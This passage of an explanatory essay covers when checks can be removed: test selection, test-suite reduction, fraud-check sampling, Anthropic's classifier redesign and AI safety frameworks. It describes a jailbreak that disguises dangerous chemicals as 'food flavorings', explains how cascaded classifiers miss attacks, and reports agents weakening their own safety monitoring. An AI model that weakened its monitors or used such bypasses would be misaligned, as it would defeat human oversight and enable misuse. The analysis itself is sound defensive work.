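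The model treats minor and severe defects alike. This is reasonable for tests at this level, since any defect they find halts development until someone fixes it. But it would be a serious flaw in a model for safety checks, where one missed case may do a thousand times as much harm as another.

### Meta's learned test selection

Meta, then called Facebook, trained a machine-learning model on past test results to choose which tests to run on each code change. In live use, this halved the cost of testing, and developers were still told about more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

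The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to reveal it. It is also more useful because it measures how well the remaining tests together catch faulty changes. Counting only missed test failures would make the selection look up to fifty times as harmful as it was.

A test's past failures help teams judge whether it is worth running. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that past failures cannot identify a test that is about to fail for the first time, so the system it describes also analyzes what each change does to the code.

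### What teams lose when they delete tests

Some teams permanently remove tests that appear redundant, which researchers call test-suite reduction. A common method keeps just enough tests to run every line of code that the full set ran. Researchers usually judge the result by planting small artificial faults and counting how many the smaller set misses.

Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, compared that measure with what happened later in 32 open-source projects. They created reduced sets of tests at 321 points in the projects' histories and checked them against 1,478 later occasions when real tests failed.

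On average, the method kept about half of the tests and lost only 2.7% of the planted faults, but the reduced sets did much worse on the real failures. With one version of the method, they missed at least one fault on 26% of the later occasions if all the failures on each occasion came from a single fault, and on 52% if every failed test revealed a separate fault. Choosing tests by the planted faults they caught lowered these figures to 11–13% and 34–36%.

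One project had 753 tests, and the method classified 419 of them as redundant. On a later occasion, the only test that failed was one of those 419, so without it the developers would have seen no failures.

Two tests can run the same lines of code but check different things, so that overlap is weak evidence that one can replace the other. The planted faults were also already in the code when the researchers reduced the tests, while the real faults came with later changes. An ablation on today's cases likewise doesn't test whether a check would catch failures that later changes introduce.

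Shi and colleagues found that neither the number of tests removed nor the drop in planted faults detected predicted the later losses well. A reduced set's record on earlier real failures was a better but still unreliable predictor. Only about 20% of the tests ever failed in later builds, so the projects could have made very large cuts without missing anything if they had known which tests would fail.

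### Why skipping a test is safer than removing a runtime check

Faulty code stays faulty until someone changes it, so if a team skips a test on Monday and runs it on Thursday, the test will usually find the same defect three days later. Google runs some quick tests before a change enters its shared code and more thorough ones afterwards, according to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*.

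A runtime check usually runs only once on each action. If nobody checks a command that deletes a live database, running the check later will reveal the mistake but not restore the data. If a team skips a test, a later run shows what they missed and so gives evidence of the test's value, but the cases missed after an operator removes a runtime check may never be discovered.

The advantage disappears if nobody runs the test later, so deleting a test is riskier than skipping it. It also disappears if the software reaches customers or an attacker finds the defect before the test is run.

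Operators can sometimes make a runtime check more like a test by making the action it guards reversible. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a nightly check can still prevent their permanent loss. A bank that holds large transfers until morning can replace a fast check with a slow one. The operator should make the action reversible before relaxing the check.

### Unneeded inputs and noisy alerts in machine learning

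A machine-learning system can accumulate inputs that no longer improve its predictions. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google advised teams to look for such inputs regularly by leaving out one at a time and measuring the effect. They recommended this for safety as well as financial reasons, since an unneeded input can still change or break.

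In one example, a company introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the model. New products have only a new number, but the model still uses the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the predictions suddenly get worse.

This method has the same weakness as removing safety checks one at a time, because either of a product's two numbers may look unnecessary while the other is present. An input that matters only in rare, dangerous cases will also barely affect average accuracy, so the team needs to measure its effect on those cases separately.

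Teams also monitor the inputs, with alerts for missing data and for drift, a gradual change in the values. These alerts can become too numerous to be useful. Suppose a team tests each of 200 inputs every day at the usual 5% significance level. Even if nothing has changed, it will get about 10 false alerts a day. Removing half of the tests would still leave about 5 a day. Keeping all 200 but lowering the threshold to 0.01% would leave about one every 50 days, though small changes would take longer to detect.

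An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Teams can judge an alert better by how often it led someone to fix a real problem that no other alert had already revealed than by how often it fires. If it never did, the team can stop sending it to staff but keep recording it. After the next incident, they can check whether it would have given the first warning.

### Letting a random sample through

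A payments company can find out how often it blocks honest customers by letting through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block, as recommended in the Stripe talk described earlier.

Suppose a fraud check blocks 10,000 payments a month. The company lets through a random 2% of these, or 200 payments, and 120 turn out to be fraudulent. It can estimate that about 60% of the check's blocks are correct, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 67%. The check therefore stops about 6,000 fraudulent payments a month and about 4,000 legitimate ones. If the average fraud costs $50, the experiment costs $6,000 a month.

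The company can reduce that cost by letting through fewer of the most suspicious payments. It then has to weight the results. If payment i had a chance pᵢ of getting through, the estimated number of frauds among all the payments the check flagged is

Σ 1/pᵢ

where the sum covers the payments that got through and proved fraudulent. A fraud with a 10% chance of getting through counts as 10, and one with a 0.5% chance counts as 200. A few heavily weighted cases can make the estimate very uncertain, so the saving has its own price.

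The experiment should override only the check under study. If the sampled payments also skip the other checks, the company learns how many frauds the check flags but not how many of those the other checks would miss.

Random samples also let attackers get through by trying repeatedly. Someone with a 2% chance of getting through on each attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. The company can prevent this by making one random choice for each customer and applying it to all of that customer's attempts, provided that attackers can't easily open new accounts.

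Letting harm through to measure it is unethical when the harm is severe or irreversible, or when it falls on people who have not agreed to the risk and whom the operator cannot fully compensate. A payments company can refund a stolen $50, but a hospital cannot withhold a dose check from random children to see how many overdoses follow, and an AI company cannot answer a random sample of requests for help with a biological weapon. A smaller sample does not solve the problem, because a single case may do enormous harm.

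In these cases an operator can ask experts to review a sample of blocked actions and judge whether each was dangerous. The operator can also run blocked actions through the remaining checks on an isolated copy of the system to see whether any of those checks would have stopped them.

### How Anthropic replaced two classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of replacing a safeguard. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models meant to keep people from getting dangerous information out of Claude, especially on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs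 by 23.7%.

The two classifiers could miss the same attacks because neither judged the prompt and the answer together. An attacker could tell the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so the answer would look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt.

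This classifier needed more computation, so the team then tried a cascade, in which a smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model it protects. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed.

The team compared the systems by paying people to attack them. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if the attack got a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

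| System | Computation (old design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The very large fall in computation is hardly in doubt, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because few vulnerabilities were found. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The single vulnerability in the final system is consistent with a true rate of up to 28 per million, above the rate measured for the old design. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the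 questions and payments between rounds.

Other results favour the new design. Attackers found four ways to get all eight questions answered under the old system and none under the final one. But such tests can miss weaknesses. No paid attacker found a way to get full answers to all eight questions from the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

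Refusals fell by less than the 87% that Anthropic reports. The company's starting figure of 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested the original system on 5,000 random conversations, so it represents only about 19 additional refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused 0.073% of live requests. The final system refused about a third fewer than that, and both intermediate systems refused fewer still.

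None of the four systems compared has both the exchange classifier and the old answer classifier, so the results do not show how many attacks the answer classifier would have caught that the exchange classifier missed. The team noted that the exchange classifier could work alongside the answer classifier as an extra layer, but chose the simpler design.

A cascade also provides less redundancy than its two stages suggest. If either of two checks can block an attack, and they miss cases independently, the joint miss rate is m₁m₂. In a cascade, an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second, so the miss rate is

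m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

where m₂ is the share that the second stage misses among the cases it receives. With miss rates of 2% and 5%, two independent blocking checks would miss 0.1% of attacks, but a cascade would miss 6.9%. The first stage therefore has to flag nearly every attack, even if it also flags many harmless requests. The team set the smaller classifier in its two-stage cascade to do this on known attacks.

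The probe also improves decisions in the second stage, where the system combines its score with the classifier's. On jailbreak attempts, these two scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though the team trained them all on similar data. This fits Yang's finding that adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another of the same kind. The team chose the weights for combining the scores using the same attacks it used to measure the result, which may somewhat overstate the benefit, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

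This is good evidence for replacing two checks with a cheaper system that performs at least roughly as well, but it is not evidence that either original check was redundant. Anthropic did not claim that either was.

### When company policies allow weaker safeguards

AI companies publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These frameworks generally require a level of protection rather than a particular number of checks, so a company can replace one safeguard with another without lowering its standard.

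Anthropic's original 2023 policy required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. The October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

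Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy has sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, including external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A risk report would be the natural place for the company to explain why it had weakened a safeguard.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a similar exception. If another company released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

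Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, before releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The company planned to update the safety case and the safeguards after release as evidence about the risks changed.

The exceptions for competitors rest on the claim that a safeguard is redundant if attackers can get the same help from another company's model, since it then prevents little harm. A check similarly adds little if another check would stop the same action, but when a competitor's model provides the help, the harm still happens.

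This reasoning has the same danger as removing checks one at a time. Each company could lower its safeguards because its own change adds little risk, until no model has strong ones. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the competitor reduces this danger but does not eliminate it, because each company could still keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than the weakest competitor's.

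These exceptions allow a lower standard based on what other companies do and how much risk remains, not on a low override rate.

### What a safety case would require

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer asks testers to try to get dangerous help from the assistant and records how long they need to get past the safeguards. It then estimates how many real attackers would be willing to spend that long, and whether the resulting risk is below a fixed threshold.

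Removing a safeguard would undermine several parts of the argument:

- The case assumes that the safeguards stay in place and remain effective.
- It assumes that the safeguards in the test protect no better than those in use. If the developer tested the system with a check and then removes it, the test may overstate the protection.
- It assumes that the developer can notice a rising risk and correct it within a set period, one month in the example. The removed check may have supplied some of the warnings.

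The developer would therefore have to repeat the test without the check and recalculate the risk.

Measuring how long attackers need can reveal a safeguard's benefits that counting blocked requests would miss. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse the assistant, and getting past all the safeguards takes 100 hours. If 2% persist that long, 20 succeed. Without account bans, it would take 40 hours, and if 10% persist that long, 100 would succeed. The bans would therefore prevent 80 successes a year, even though a ban acts on accounts and may never block a dangerous request directly. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring bans separately because constantly banning the testers would interrupt the rest of the test.

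Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases usually focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. In older safety-critical industries, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until the system leaves service. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout their design, and that tests are only part of the evidence.

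The criticism is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues, whose hypothetical developer keeps testing the safeguards after release, but it matters when a team is deciding whether to remove a check. If the safety case records only that the complete system passed its tests, a later team will not know why each check is there or which others depend on it. A case maintained from the start would contain this information, and the team could update it before removing anything.

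### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its AI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. No person had decided to remove a check. *Masked Erosion* had shown that agents can lose safeguards while improving their own instructions, but in those experiments the researchers proposed most of the deletions.

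An agent that weakens a monitor can also distort the evidence about whether the monitor is redundant, by adding periods without alerts to its record. Evaluators need to exclude those periods, which requires a separate record of when the monitor was working.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's settings outside the agent's permissions and requiring a person's specific approval for any change. A general instruction such as "fix whatever is slowing this down" should never count as approval to change a safeguard. A second system can also send the monitor known bad cases at random times and raise an alarm if the monitor fails to respond.

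### The missing public record

There is no public record of a leading AI developer removing a safeguard against catastrophic misuse because an ablation showed it to be redundant, and no public study of what happened after such a removal.

The closest cases are replacements, such as the new classifiers. Anthropic also made a classifier, instead of the user, the default reviewer of most commands in its coding agent. The evidence about redundancy is better in this second case, because the study with planted commands showed roughly what the company would lose if people stopped reviewing commands.

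AI companies probably retire filters and monitors as part of routine maintenance. Without published records, outsiders can't tell how often companies base those decisions on a low override rate, or how often they have had to restore a check.
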